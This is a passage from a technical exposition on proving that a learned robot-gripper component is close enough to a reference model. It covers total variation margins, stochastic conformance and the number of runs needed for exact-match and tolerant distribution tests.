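Sometimes the sum is almost exact. If the reference never drops anything and the component has a 0.001 probability of dropping the object at each grasp, the probability of a drop in ten grasps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.00996, and the sum gives a bound of 0.01. No general method can therefore give a much tighter bound at this scale.

When the errors are large, the sum can exceed 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. If the TV is at most ε on every input, a better bound for k uses is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, because two systems that have agreed so far can agree on the next use with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten uses at ε = 0.1, this gives 0.65 instead of 1. The simulation lemma has the same weakness. In the version from *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies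 the average TV by 19,800. Since the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, the bound is useless once the average TV passes about 0.005. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) calls the original lemma "quite loose" for this reason and derives a version that is as tight as possible.

The sum also leaves out how later stages change the effect of an error. Two small errors can cancel, for instance if one component drops slightly more objects than its reference and another drops slightly fewer. A later stage can also remove an error. If a camera measures each object's pose again and a second arm straightens the object, an error in the resting pose may not affect the next grasp, although it still counts in full towards the TV. When only drops matter and the pose affects nothing downstream, the engineers can group the million cells into "dropped" and "not dropped" and apply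 the margin to those two outcomes.

When a component has a small, steady bias, the TV over many uses grows more slowly than the sum of the per-use TVs. Suppose the reference leaves an object upright half the time and the component does so with probability 0.503, independently at each grasp. The TV is 0.003 per use, three times the margin, and the sum over ten uses is 0.03. The actual TV over all ten outcomes is about 0.0074, which is within the proof's limit of 0.01. Engineers can show this with KL, which adds exactly over independent uses. The KL over ten uses is ten times 0.000018, or 0.00018, so by Pinsker's inequality the TV is at most 0.0095. However, this method requires a KL bound, and therefore some assumption that excludes outputs too rare to appear in the samples.

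### Stochastic conformance

TV has no way to accept a small, harmless shift. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a criterion that does. They run two systems on the same input, obtain trajectories Y₁ and Y₂, and measure the distance d between them, for example the largest gap at any moment. The systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if

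$$\Pr\big(d(Y_1,Y_2)\le\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here ε is a physical distance and δ is the share of runs allowed to exceed it. Component A from the table conforms with ε = 1 mm and δ = 0. Component B conforms at the same ε only if δ is at least 0.001, so the criterion distinguishes the two components, which Wasserstein distance could not do.

Qin and colleagues argue that divergences are unsuitable for this comparison. In their first example, one system always outputs 0 and the other always outputs ε. The outputs differ by only ε, but the KL divergence is infinite. This objection is fair, and it also applies to TV. In their second example, both systems draw independently from the same wide uniform distribution. The divergence is zero, but the two draws are usually far apart, so the systems fail the conformance criterion.

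The second example shows a weakness in conformance rather than in divergences, at least for carrying over a proof. Two systems with identical distributions have the same probability of an accident. Conformance fails here only because the pairs were independent, and a tester who could feed both systems the same random numbers would find no gap. Under the best possible pairing, the probability that two outputs differ equals the TV between their distributions. Conformance with ε = 0 then amounts to a TV bound of δ, and a larger ε relaxes it.

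A guarantee about the reference transfers to the component with a smaller margin. Let C be a score for how well a trajectory meets its specification, and suppose that C changes by no more than the distance between trajectories. If the reference trajectory Y₁ scores at least c with probability 1 − δ̄, then the component's trajectory Y₂ scores at least c − ε with probability 1 − δ − δ̄. The proof adds the probability that the reference scores below c to the probability that the trajectories are more than ε apart. Suppose the reference sets objects down at least 5 mm inside the tray's edge with probability 0.99, and the component conforms with ε = 3 mm and δ = 0.01. The component then sets them down at least 2 mm inside with probability 0.98. If the reference is proved only to land objects in the tray, with no minimum clearance, no guarantee transfers.

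Qin and colleagues estimate ε by conformal prediction, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys. The tester collects K pairs of trajectories, sorts their distances in increasing order, and sets ε to the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A new pair then falls within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001, this requires at least 999 pairs. However, that probability is an average over possible calibration data sets. With exactly 999 pairs, more than 0.001 of new pairs would exceed ε in up to 37% of data sets. To be 95% confident that the bound holds for the data set actually collected, the tester needs 2,995 pairs, as in the earlier example of a rare drop.

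The experiments confirm the transfer theorem but show that its bound can be loose. For a simple simulated car with two controllers, 3,000 calibration pairs gave ε = 0.71 at δ = 0.05, and 95.2% of new pairs fell within that distance. The first controller met its specification with a clearance of 0.30, so the theorem guaranteed the second a clearance of at least −0.41, which doesn't rule out a violation. The second controller's measured clearance was 0.11.

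In a driving simulator, Qin and colleagues compared two learned lane-keeping controllers that had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre. They found ε = 1.88, so a transferred guarantee would require the first controller to stay within 0.37. The runs started up to 1 from the centre, so most began outside that limit.

The paper also defines a version based on tail risk, the average over the worst outcomes. In an F-16 flight simulation with altered controller settings, both versions of the simulation cleared the altitude floor by 62.3 on this measure, but the transferred bound only ruled out falling more than 138 below it. The theorem assumes that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. Value-at-risk, a quantile, does not satisfy this in general, although the paper says the theorem also works for it.

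Qin and colleagues define conformance between whole systems, so their definition doesn't give a margin for one component. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that a chain of conforming models conforms to the chain of real subsystems. Here, a model conforms if the set of outputs it can reach contains every output of the real subsystem. Errors don't have to be added up along the chain, since each model's set already includes its uncertainty. But the sets carry no probabilities. For the gripper, a set wide enough to include every rare drop would show only that a drop is possible.

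Members of the same research group have since returned to using divergences to measure the gap between a simulator and the real system. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) train a deterministic substitute for a simulator, compute the states it can reach, and enlarge that set to allow for differences from the deployed system. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the allowance. If the TV between simulated and real trajectories is at most ε, an event with probability β in simulation has probability at least β − ε in reality. They assume that engineers already know ε, but for a learned component, engineers have to establish it from samples.

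## Counting samples for an exact-match test

Suppose the engineers fix one grasp setting and want to know the number of runs, m, that an exact-match test needs there. Each run ends in one of n cells (a million for the gripper). The test should usually pass a component that matches the reference exactly and usually fail one at distance ε or more. The published formulas for m measure ε in ℓ1 distance, which is twice the TV distance, and this section does the same. The main example uses ε = 0.1, which is a TV distance of 0.05.

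The obvious method is to estimate the probability of every cell and compare the estimates with the reference. Learning a distribution this way takes on the order of n/ε² samples, according to *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013). With a constant factor of 1, that is 100 million runs. An identity test needs only on the order of √n/ε², or 100,000, because it answers one yes-or-no question instead of estimating a million probabilities. With 100,000 runs, at least 90% of the cells stay empty, so the evidence has to come from cells that contain more than one run.

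### Counting coincidences

The simplest case is a uniform reference, which gives every cell probability 1/n. Goldreich and Ron proposed a test for it in 2000, while working on a problem about graphs. The tester counts the pairs of runs that end in the same cell. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of runs, and if the component gives cell y probability P(y), each pair coincides with probability ΣP(y)². The expected count is therefore

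$$\mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\sum_y P(y)^2 .$$

P(y) can be written as 1/n + a(y), where the deviations a(y) add up to zero. Then ΣP(y)² = 1/n + Σa(y)², so the uniform distribution produces the fewest coincidences. At distance ε or more, the absolute deviations add up to at least ε, so their squares add up to at least ε²/n by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Such a component produces, on average, at least 1 + ε² times as many coincidences as one that matches the reference. With 100,000 runs, the expected number of coincidences is 5,000 for a matching component and at least 5,050 for one at distance 0.1 or more.

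The tester fails the component if the count reaches a threshold between these two numbers. The halfway point is 5,025. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) sets the threshold three quarters of the way up, which here is about 5,038, because its tester must also pass distributions that are very slightly uneven.

The threshold works only if the gap between the expected counts is large compared with chance variation. The gap is about m²ε²/(2n), and the standard deviation of the count under equality is about m/√(2n). Their ratio is

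$$u=\frac{m\,\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2n}} .$$

The gap grows with the square of m and the noise only in proportion to m, so the ratio of gap to noise reaches any fixed value once m is a large enough multiple of √n/ε². The same arithmetic explains the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance of a shared birthday. With 1,000 runs and a million equally likely cells, there is about a 60% chance that no two runs land in the same cell, which leaves the tester with no coincidences to count.

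Goldreich and Ron could prove only that √n/ε⁴ runs are enough, which is 10 million in the example. Other tests reached √n/ε² first, and for years nobody knew whether the original test needed more runs or the bound was just too high. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that √n/ε² runs are enough for the original test too. They did this by calculating more exactly the variance that arises because two pairs that share a run don't coincide independently.

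### References that are not uniform

The gripper's reference gives some resting poses far more probability than others, but the tester can split the likely cells to even this out. If the reference gives a cell probability 0.00005, which is 50 times 1/n, the tester divides it into about 50 parts and assigns each run that lands there to a part at random. The ℓ1 distance stays the same because the tester splits both distributions in the same way. The reference becomes nearly uniform over at most about 2n parts, so the order of the sample count doesn't change. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) derives tests for many problems from this kind of splitting.

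Another solution is to keep the cells and weight them. Let Q(y) be the reference's probability for cell y and X(y) the number of runs that land there. Daskalakis and colleagues analyse the statistic

$$Z=\sum_y\frac{\big(X(y)-mQ(y)\big)^2-X(y)}{mQ(y)} .$$

Without the subtracted X(y), Z is the chi-squared statistic that Pearson introduced in 1900. The calculation is simpler if the number of runs varies slightly at random, following a Poisson distribution with mean m, because the counts in different cells are then independent. If the component equals the reference, Z has mean 0 and each cell contributes a variance of 2, so the standard deviation is √(2n). If it doesn't, the mean is m Σ(P(y) − Q(y))²/Q(y), which is at least mε² by Cauchy–Schwarz. The ratio of this lower bound to the standard deviation is again mε²/√(2n). When the reference is uniform and the number of runs is fixed, Z is the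 coincidence count rescaled and shifted by constants.

The subtraction matters when some cells are very unlikely. Suppose the reference gives a cell a probability of one in a billion. In 100,000 runs, the expected count in that cell is 0.0001. A single run landing there adds about 10,000 to Pearson's statistic but changes Z by only −2. If there are many such cells, even a perfect component will land in a few of them, and Pearson's statistic will rise sharply each time. Two runs in the same unlikely cell are much stronger evidence of a difference, and they add about 20,000 to Z.

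### Why no test can use far fewer runs

Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proved that every test needs on the order of √n/ε² runs in the worst case. His proof uses components that are very hard to detect. He grouped the n cells of a uniform reference into pairs. In each pair, he raised the probability of one cell, chosen by a fair coin toss, to (1 + ε)/n and lowered the other's to (1 − ε)/n. Each of these components is at distance exactly ε from the reference.

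Suppose the tester knows the pairing but not the results of the tosses. If a pair of cells contains only one run, that run doesn't help the tester distinguish the component from the reference. Either cell could be the raised one, so averaged over the toss, each has probability 1/n, exactly as under the reference.

A second run in the same pair of cells does carry information, but very little. Compared with the reference, the two runs are more likely to share a cell by a factor of

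$$\tfrac12\big[(1+\varepsilon)^2+(1-\varepsilon)^2\big]=1+\varepsilon^2,$$

and less likely to land in different cells by a factor of 1 − ε². At ε = 0.1, each such pair of runs therefore changes the odds by only 1%, in one direction or the other. About m²/n pairs of runs fall in the same pair of cells, which is 10,000 pairs for 100,000 runs. If the component equals the reference, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical remainder is 1% times the square root of 10,000, a total change of about 1 in the logarithm of the odds. In general the remainder is about mε²/√n. The evidence is decisive only when this is well above 1, which again requires a multiple of √n/ε² runs.

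Paninski's proof also gives a limit for a specific number of runs. It implies that the two error rates of any test add up to at least

$$1-\tfrac12\sqrt{e^{m^2\varepsilon^4/n}-1},$$

or about 0.34 for 100,000 runs in the example. No test with that many runs can keep both error rates below 17% for every component at this distance.

A trained network's errors are probably smoother than a separate coin toss for every pair of resting poses, but a tester who assumes nothing about the errors has to allow for the worst case.

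### When the reference is only a simulator

If the physics model is only a simulator, the task is closeness testing. Chan and colleagues proved that this takes on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{n^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}}\right)$$

samples from each distribution. In the example the second term is the larger, and it gives about 215,000 runs of the component and 215,000 of the simulator.

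Their test uses the counts X(y) from the component and Y(y) from the simulator, summing over the cells that contain at least one run:

$$W=\sum_y\frac{\big(X(y)-Y(y)\big)^2-X(y)-Y(y)}{X(y)+Y(y)} .$$

If the two distributions are equal, each run in a cell is equally likely to have come from either side. The squared difference then averages X(y) + Y(y), so W averages 0. A cell with a single run always contributes 0. If the distributions are at distance ε, the mean of W is at least m²ε²/(4n + 2m). When they are equal, the standard deviation of W is at most about the smaller of √(2m) and √(2n).

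These two expressions produce the two terms of the bound. When m is much smaller than n, the mean is about m²ε²/(4n) and the noise can be as large as √(2m). For the mean to exceed the noise, m^(3/2) must be at least a constant multiple of n/ε², so m must be at least of order n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). When m is larger than n, the mean is of order mε² and the noise is of order √n, so m must be at least of order √n/ε², as before.

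Testing against an unknown reference takes more samples because the tester doesn't know how many coincidences to expect. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes a hard pair of distributions that Valiant used to prove the n^(2/3) bound. In a version with round numbers, the component and the simulator both spread half their probability evenly over the same 10,000 cells. Each spreads its other half over its own separate set of 250,000 cells. The TV distance is 0.5, which is large. A tester who had the reference's probabilities would notice within a few runs that the component was reaching cells to which the reference gives probability zero.

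With only 5,000 runs of each, the tester can't easily detect this difference. The 10,000 shared cells produce about 625 matches between a component run and a simulator run. If the two distributions were equal, the other half of the probability would add about 25 more. But the number of matches in the shared cells varies by nearly 30 by chance, so the absence of those 25 is hard to distinguish from random variation.

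Splitting the likely cells would remove this noise, but the tester first has to spend samples on finding them. Diakonikolas and Kane worked out how the costs on the two sides trade off. If the tester draws m₁ samples from one distribution, at least as many as the closeness bound requires, the number needed from the other is on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{m_1}\,\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

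With a million runs of the simulator, the engineers need only 100,000 runs of the component, the same number as if they had the formula. The larger batch can come from either the simulator or the component, whichever is easier to run.

### Concentrated references

The bounds so far are for the worst case with n cells. In identity testing, the worst reference is the uniform one. A gripper that works well usually sets the object down in a small part of the space, and such a reference is cheaper to test. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, found the order of the sample count for every known reference individually. It depends on the 2/3-norm,

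$$\|Q\|_{2/3}=\Big(\sum_y Q(y)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

which equals √k for a uniform distribution over k cells. The tester first removes the most likely cell from Q, and then removes the least likely cells until their total probability is about ε. If Q′ is what remains, the count is on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac1\varepsilon,\ \frac{\|Q'\|_{2/3}}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Suppose the reference spreads 99.5% of its probability evenly over 1,000 cells, for instance a block of 10 bins in each coordinate, and the remaining 0.5% evenly over the other 999,000. At ε = 0.1, the removal step drops all 999,000 unlikely cells and 95 of the likely ones. The norm of the remaining probabilities is about 27, so the formula gives about 2,700 runs instead of 100,000.

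Removing the unlikely cells is safe because the published test counts all the runs in them together, which would reveal a large error. If the component put an extra 5% of its probability there, about 150 of the 2,700 runs would land in those cells, compared with about 14 under the reference. Removing the most likely cell is safe because any probability the component adds or removes there has to come from or go to other cells, so at least half of the ℓ1 distance is in those other cells. If the reference always gives the same output, the number of runs needed falls to the order of 1/ε, as in the earlier example of a reference that never drops an object.

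For the remaining cells, the test uses the numerator of Z but divides by Q(y)^(2/3) instead of Q(y). This gives relatively less weight to unlikely cells, whose combined noise can hide a large difference in likely ones. In one of the paper's examples, the reference gives two cells a probability of 1/4 each and spreads the rest evenly over 500,000 others, while the component gives those two cells 1/8 and 3/8. After 10,000 runs the difference is obvious in the raw counts, which are about 1,250 and 3,750 instead of 2,500 each. But in Pearson's statistic it amounts to only about 0.2 standard deviations of the noise from the 500,000 unlikely cells. Subtracting X(y) in the numerator raises that to about 1.2, and then dividing by Q(y)^(2/3) instead of Q(y) raises it to about 39, even with the most likely cell left out.

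Valiant and Valiant say they have no simple explanation for the exponent. A later chapter, *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing and Learning*, connects it to the lower bound. The hardest components to detect have random errors in each cell, as in Paninski's construction, and those errors are hardest to detect when each one is proportional to Q(y)^(2/3).

Testing against a simulator also takes fewer runs when its output is concentrated. Diakonikolas and Kane give a closeness test that estimates how concentrated the distributions are as it draws samples, and stops sooner when they are more concentrated. For the reference with 1,000 likely cells, their bound is about 6,000 runs from each side instead of 215,000, though it omits logarithmic factors that could make the number several times larger.

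### Run counts for the gripper

The margin for the sequence of ten grasps was a TV of 0.001, or ε = 0.002. This is a fiftieth of the distance in the example, so the counts for learning and for worst-case identity testing rise by a factor of 2,500. The table gives the number of runs of the component at one grasp setting, with every constant set to 1.

| Task | TV 0.05 | TV 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the distribution | 100 million | 250 billion |
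| Closeness testing | 215,000 | 250 million |
| Identity testing, worst case | 100,000 | 250 million |
| Identity testing, 1,000 likely cells | 2,700 | 10 million |

At the smaller margin, having a formula for the reference no longer reduces the order of the worst-case count. The two terms in the closeness bound both equal a million samples when ε is n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million cells. At smaller ε, the tester has more runs than cells and can use the samples to tell the likely cells from the unlikely ones. The concentrated reference needs relatively more samples than before, because the tester can now ignore only 0.2% of the probability and the rest of the unlikely cells count towards the norm. Testing the drop rate alone at this margin took only about 16,000 runs, far fewer than 10 million.

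These figures show how the required number of runs grows, but they aren't suitable for deciding how many runs to use in a test. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives the constant for a uniform reference. When n is large, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is close to 2Φ(−u/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and u is the same signal-to-noise ratio as in the coincidence test. With 100,000 runs at ε = 0.1, u is 0.71 and this sum is about 0.72, compared with 1 for tossing a coin. Reducing both error rates to 5% takes about 465,000 runs, and 1% takes about 658,000. To reach 1%, the majority-vote method described earlier would need 83 batches of about 122,000 runs, or about 10 million in total.

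At the margin of 0.001, a test with error rates of 5% needs about 1.16 billion runs per setting. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes 13 days for one setting and nearly four years for all 100. Canonne and colleagues show that a tolerant test can need far more runs.

Kipnis's formula is a limit for large n, not a guarantee. Diakonikolas and colleagues do prove a guarantee for the coincidence test, but its constant is 3,200, so a 75% chance of a correct verdict at ε = 0.1 requires 320 million runs. The constant is large because their proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, a very cautious bound on chance variation. In practice, the tester can measure how often the test gives the wrong answer by running it on samples from the reference and from deliberately distorted copies of it.

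Engineers partly choose the number of cells. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the sample count grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A full pose has three position and three rotation coordinates, so 100 bins per coordinate give 10¹² cells. At ε = 0.1, the identity formula then gives 100 million runs, even with the constant set to 1.

Kipnis also uses his formula in reverse, to find the largest number of cells that a given number of runs can support. With 100,000 runs, ε = 0.1 and error rates of 5%, the limit is about 46,000 cells, or 35 bins in each of the gripper's three coordinates instead of 100. Wider bins can hide errors, because errors of opposite sign inside the same bin cancel. In a simulation with 5,000 samples, Kipnis tested a density that rose and fell 50 times around the uniform one. With too few bins, the test missed the oscillation because it averaged out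 within each bin, and with too many, the test couldn't distinguish it from noise. For error rates that add up to 0.1, his formula allowed at most 303 bins.

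## Counting samples for a test that allows small differences

An exact-match test can fail a component that is close enough for the proof, and changing the test's threshold doesn't always help. Suppose the reference is uniform over a million cells, and the component gives one cell an extra probability of 0.0001, taken evenly from the others. Its ℓ1 distance from the reference is 0.0002, but it produces about 50 extra coincidences in 100,000 runs. A component at distance 0.1 produces the same number if its errors are spread evenly over all the cells. No threshold on the number of coincidences can pass one of these components and fail the other.

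A tolerant test must usually accept a component within ε₁ of the reference and usually reject one at ε₂ or beyond, with both distances measured in ℓ1. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar need in particle physics, where researchers compare collider data with predictions from simulators they know to be slightly wrong.

### The price of tolerance

In 2010 and 2011, Valiant and Valiant settled the case where ε₁ is a constant fraction of ε₂, such as half. If both distances stay fixed while the number of cells n grows, a tolerant test needs on the order of n/log n samples, compared with √n for an exact match. For a million cells, n/log n is about 72,000 (with natural logarithms) and √n is 1,000. Researchers also knew that some exact-match tests tolerate a distance of ε₂/√n without extra samples, but they knew very little about the cases in between.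 For example, nobody knew how many samples it takes to separate a distance of n^(−1/5) from one of n^(−1/10), which are 0.063 and 0.25 for a million cells.

Canonne and colleagues filled in this range. Writing ρ for ε₁/ε₂², they proved that every tolerant identity test needs at least a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{n}{\log n}\max(\rho,\rho^2)$$

samples, and they gave a test that needs at most a constant times

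$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon_2^2}+n\max(\rho,\rho^2).$$

The first term in each bound is for the samples an exact-match test needs, and the second is for the extra samples needed to allow small differences. The bounds differ only by a factor of log n in the second term. The table gives their values for the gripper's million cells, with ε₂ = 0.1 and every constant set to 1.

| Tolerance ε₁ in ℓ1 | The same in TV | Lower bound | Upper bound |
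|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 107,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 172,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 390,000 | 4.1 million |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.9 million | 25 million |

Learning the whole distribution takes 100 million runs on the same scale. Allowing a tolerance of half the margin requires between 19 and 250 times as many runs as testing for an exact match, and the upper figure is a quarter of the number needed for learning. The proof of the upper bound covers only tolerances below some unspecified fraction of ε₂, and one half may be too large. Earlier distance estimators handle a tolerance of one half with on the order of n/(ε₂² log n) samples, or about 7 million here.

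Allowing small differences increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor, as long as the tolerance term in the sample count is no larger than √n/ε₂². This is true when ε₁ is at most the smaller of 1/√n and ε₂/n^(1/4), which here is 0.001. That is ten times the largest tolerance previously known to meet this limit on extra samples, but only a hundredth of the margin, so the network has to be a very good copy to benefit.

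At the margin derived for ten grasps, a TV of 0.001, and a tolerance of half that margin, the lower bound rises to about 4.8 billion runs and the upper bound to about 63 billion. At 1,000 runs a second, testing one grasp setting would take between 55 days and two years. These bounds apply to testers who can only draw samples from the network. A later section explains how a tester who can also compute the network's output probabilities avoids them.

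If the reference is available only as a simulator, the tolerance terms in the bounds stay the same, and the closeness bound from the previous section replaces the exact-match term. In the example, this raises the upper bound from 25.1 to 25.2 million samples, and the tester also needs that many runs of the simulator. So when the tolerance terms dominate, having a formula for the reference saves few samples of the component.

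When the number of runs is fixed, engineers need to know the smallest gap between ε₁ and ε₂ that those runs can detect. Kania and colleagues restate the bound in this form. With 25 million runs and constants of 1, the gap is about 0.006 for any tolerance ε₁ up to 0.0002. For tolerances between 0.0002 and 0.2, it is about 0.45√ε₁, or about 0.045 at a tolerance of 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.2, the gap is also 0.2, and 25 million runs can estimate the distance itself to about the same accuracy.

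### Why the cost depends on ε₁/ε₂²

The number of samples that tolerance adds depends on ρ, not on the ratio ε₁/ε₂ alone. Separating 0.05 from 0.1 and separating 0.2 from 0.4 involve the same ratio, but ρ is 5 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second, so the upper bound falls from 25 million samples to about 1.6 million. Separating 0.0125 from 0.05 also has ρ = 5 and takes about as many samples as separating 0.05 from 0.1, although the larger distance is four times the smaller instead of twice.

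The reason is that a small error concentrated in one cell can affect a test statistic more than a large error spread over all of them. Take a uniform reference and two components:

- The one-cell component gives a single cell an extra probability of 0.025, taken evenly from the others. Its distance is 0.05, so it should pass.
- The scattered component raises half the cells' probabilities by 10% and lowers the other half's by 10%. Its distance is 0.1, so it should fail.

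The closeness statistic W from the previous section divides each cell's squared difference by the number of runs in that cell. With m runs from each side, the one-cell component adds about 0.025m to W on average and the scattered one about 0.005m. Both grow in proportion to m, so the one-cell component, which should pass, looks worse than the scattered one no matter how much data we collect.

Canonne and colleagues solved this by changing the denominator. Their statistic is

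$$Z=\sum_y\frac{\big(X(y)-Y(y)\big)^2-X(y)-Y(y)}{\hat f(y)},$$

where X(y) and Y(y) count the runs of the component and the reference in cell y. When there are at least as many runs as cells, f̂(y) estimates

$$f(y)=\max\Big(\sqrt{mn}\,|P(y)-Q(y)|,\; n\big(P(y)+Q(y)\big),\; 1\Big).$$

The tester estimates f from a separate batch of runs, so that chance errors in the denominator are independent of those in the numerator. If the reference is a formula, the tester draws the reference samples from it. The new term, which contains |P(y) − Q(y)|, becomes large only in cells where the two distributions differ a lot, and it makes the contribution of those cells proportional to the difference instead of its square.

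With this denominator, the one-cell component adds about 0.025m^(3/2)/√n to Z, and the scattered component adds about 0.005m²/n. The scattered component's contribution now grows faster with m and overtakes the other when m/n reaches 25. For a million cells, that is 25 million runs, as in the table.

The same comparison gives each term of the upper bound. A scattered error of size ε₂ adds on the order of m²ε₂²/n. With at least n runs, an error of size ε₁ adds at most on the order of m^(3/2)ε₁/√n, so the scattered error is larger once m exceeds a constant multiple of n(ε₁/ε₂²)². With fewer than n runs, the denominator is the larger of m(P(y) + Q(y)) and 1, and an error of size ε₁ can add on the order of mε₁, so m must exceed a constant multiple of nε₁/ε₂². The scattered error must also exceed the random noise, which is on the order of m/√n for a known reference, so m must also exceed a constant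 multiple of the exact-match term, √n/ε₂².

The tester doesn't need to choose ε₁, because the threshold for Z depends only on ε₂, m and n. As the number of runs grows, the test passes components at larger distances, up to some fixed fraction of ε₂, whereas an exact-match test becomes stricter.

Kania and colleagues found that squaring causes the same problem in a simpler setting, where the tester measures d numbers with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and asks whether all of them are zero. The sum of squares and the sum of absolute values work equally well for testing an exact match, up to a constant. But the sum of squares keeps its guarantee only up to a total deviation of about σd^(1/4), compared with σ√d for the sum of absolute values. For a million numbers, these limits are about 32σ and 1,000σ. The familiar chi-squared statistic, which sums squares, is therefore a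 poor choice when small differences are acceptable.

### Matching moments

The lower bound comes from pairs of components that produce nearly the same data, although one should pass and the other should fail. In a simple example, the reference is again uniform, and the scattered component raises or lowers every cell's probability by 10%, with a coin toss deciding the direction for each cell. The patchy component changes the probabilities of a random quarter of the cells by 20%, also up or down by coin toss, and leaves the rest unchanged. Its distance from the reference is a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05.

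The average squared change is 0.01 for both components, since a quarter of 0.04 is 0.01. They therefore produce the same expected number of coincidences. The average cubed change is zero for both, so groups of three runs in the same cell are equally common. These averages of powers are called moments. The fourth moment is the first that differs: it is 0.0001 for the scattered component and 0.0004 for the patchy one.

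Only cells with at least four runs can therefore help the tester. In 100,000 runs there are on average between four and five groups of four runs in the same cell, and the expected numbers for the two components differ by about 0.03%. The best possible test of this pair has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.06(m/n)². The ratio is 0.06 at a million runs, which is barely better than guessing, and reaches 1 only at about 4 million, whereas an exact-match test needs on the order of 100,000 runs to tell the scattered component from the reference.

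Canonne and colleagues match many more moments, a number proportional to log n. The distributions of the number of runs in a single cell then differ by at most 1/(20n) in total variation distance, so the joint distributions of the counts in all n cells differ by at most 1/20. The probability that the tester reaches any given verdict therefore differs by at most 1/20 between the close component and the far one.

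We still need to find how far apart the two distances can be when so many moments agree. The ℓ1 distance depends on the average of |x|, where x is the change in a cell's probability. Matching moments would force the two distances to be close if a low-degree polynomial could approximate |x| closely, but polynomials are smooth and |x| has a corner at zero. Kania and colleagues cite Bernstein's 1912 result that the best polynomial of degree L has a maximum error of about 0.28/L on the interval from −1 to 1. The two distances can therefore differ even when L moments match.

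Earlier proofs used this fact for ε₁ and ε₂ in a fixed ratio. Canonne and colleagues had to handle a much smaller ε₁, which changes the polynomial problem. They showed that no low-degree polynomial stays below |x| and above a shallower V-shaped curve unless ε₂ is large enough compared with ε₁.

They did not close the gap of a factor of log n between their bounds, and suggested that doing so may require a statistic that uses higher moments, since theirs uses only two. Kania and colleagues also characterise the tolerant rates only up to logarithmic factors. For the gripper, the uncertainty about the constants matters at least as much as the log n factor of 14.

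### Learning the row instead

A test that tolerates differences up to half the margin needs nearly as many samples as learning the distribution, so the engineers might prefer to estimate all the cell probabilities and compute the distance. Any estimate of the distance with a known accuracy gives a tolerant test, which rejects when the estimate is far enough above ε₁.

Chance errors in a million cells add up instead of cancelling. With 25 million runs and a uniform reference, the estimated distance for a perfect component is 0.16. The estimate is about 0.179 for the scattered component, whose true distance is 0.1, and about 0.184 for the one-cell component, whose true distance is 0.05. A threshold on the estimated distance would again favour the scattered component, even though it is farther from the reference. A threshold needs about 200 million runs to separate every component within 0.05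 from every component beyond 0.1. This figure includes its constant factor, which the figures in the table omit.

Learning has the advantage that high confidence costs very little. One run can change the estimated distance by at most 2/m, so the estimate barely varies between data sets, and most of its error is a predictable upward shift. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant identity test whose sample count is of order

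$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is the gap between the two distances and δ is the error rate. For a million cells, even an error rate of one in a billion adds only about 21 to the n in the numerator. Canonne and colleagues guarantee a correct verdict with probability 4/5, and reducing the error rate to 1% by majority vote takes 13 batches. At 25 million runs a batch, that is 325 million runs, so the more refined test may not save anything over learning when the engineers need high confidence.

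After the test, the estimated probabilities also show which resting poses the network gets wrong, and the engineers can compare the estimated distance with another margin if the proof changes.

### Concentrated references

All these counts fall if the reference puts most of its probability in a few cells. Canonne and colleagues give a version of their bound for each particular reference Q. The tester first removes the least likely cells, up to a total probability proportional to ε₂. If Q′ is what remains, the sample count is, apart from logarithmic factors,

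$$\frac{\|Q'\|_{2/3}}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\|Q'\|_{1/2}\,\rho^2+\|Q'\|_0\,\rho .$$

The 2/3-norm is the same one that appears in exact-match testing. The 1/2-norm is the square of the sum of √Q′(y) and measures how hard the distribution is to learn. ‖Q′‖₀ is the number of cells that remain. For a uniform reference, the 1/2-norm and ‖Q′‖₀ are both about n, which is why the general bound has a single n in front of ρ and ρ².

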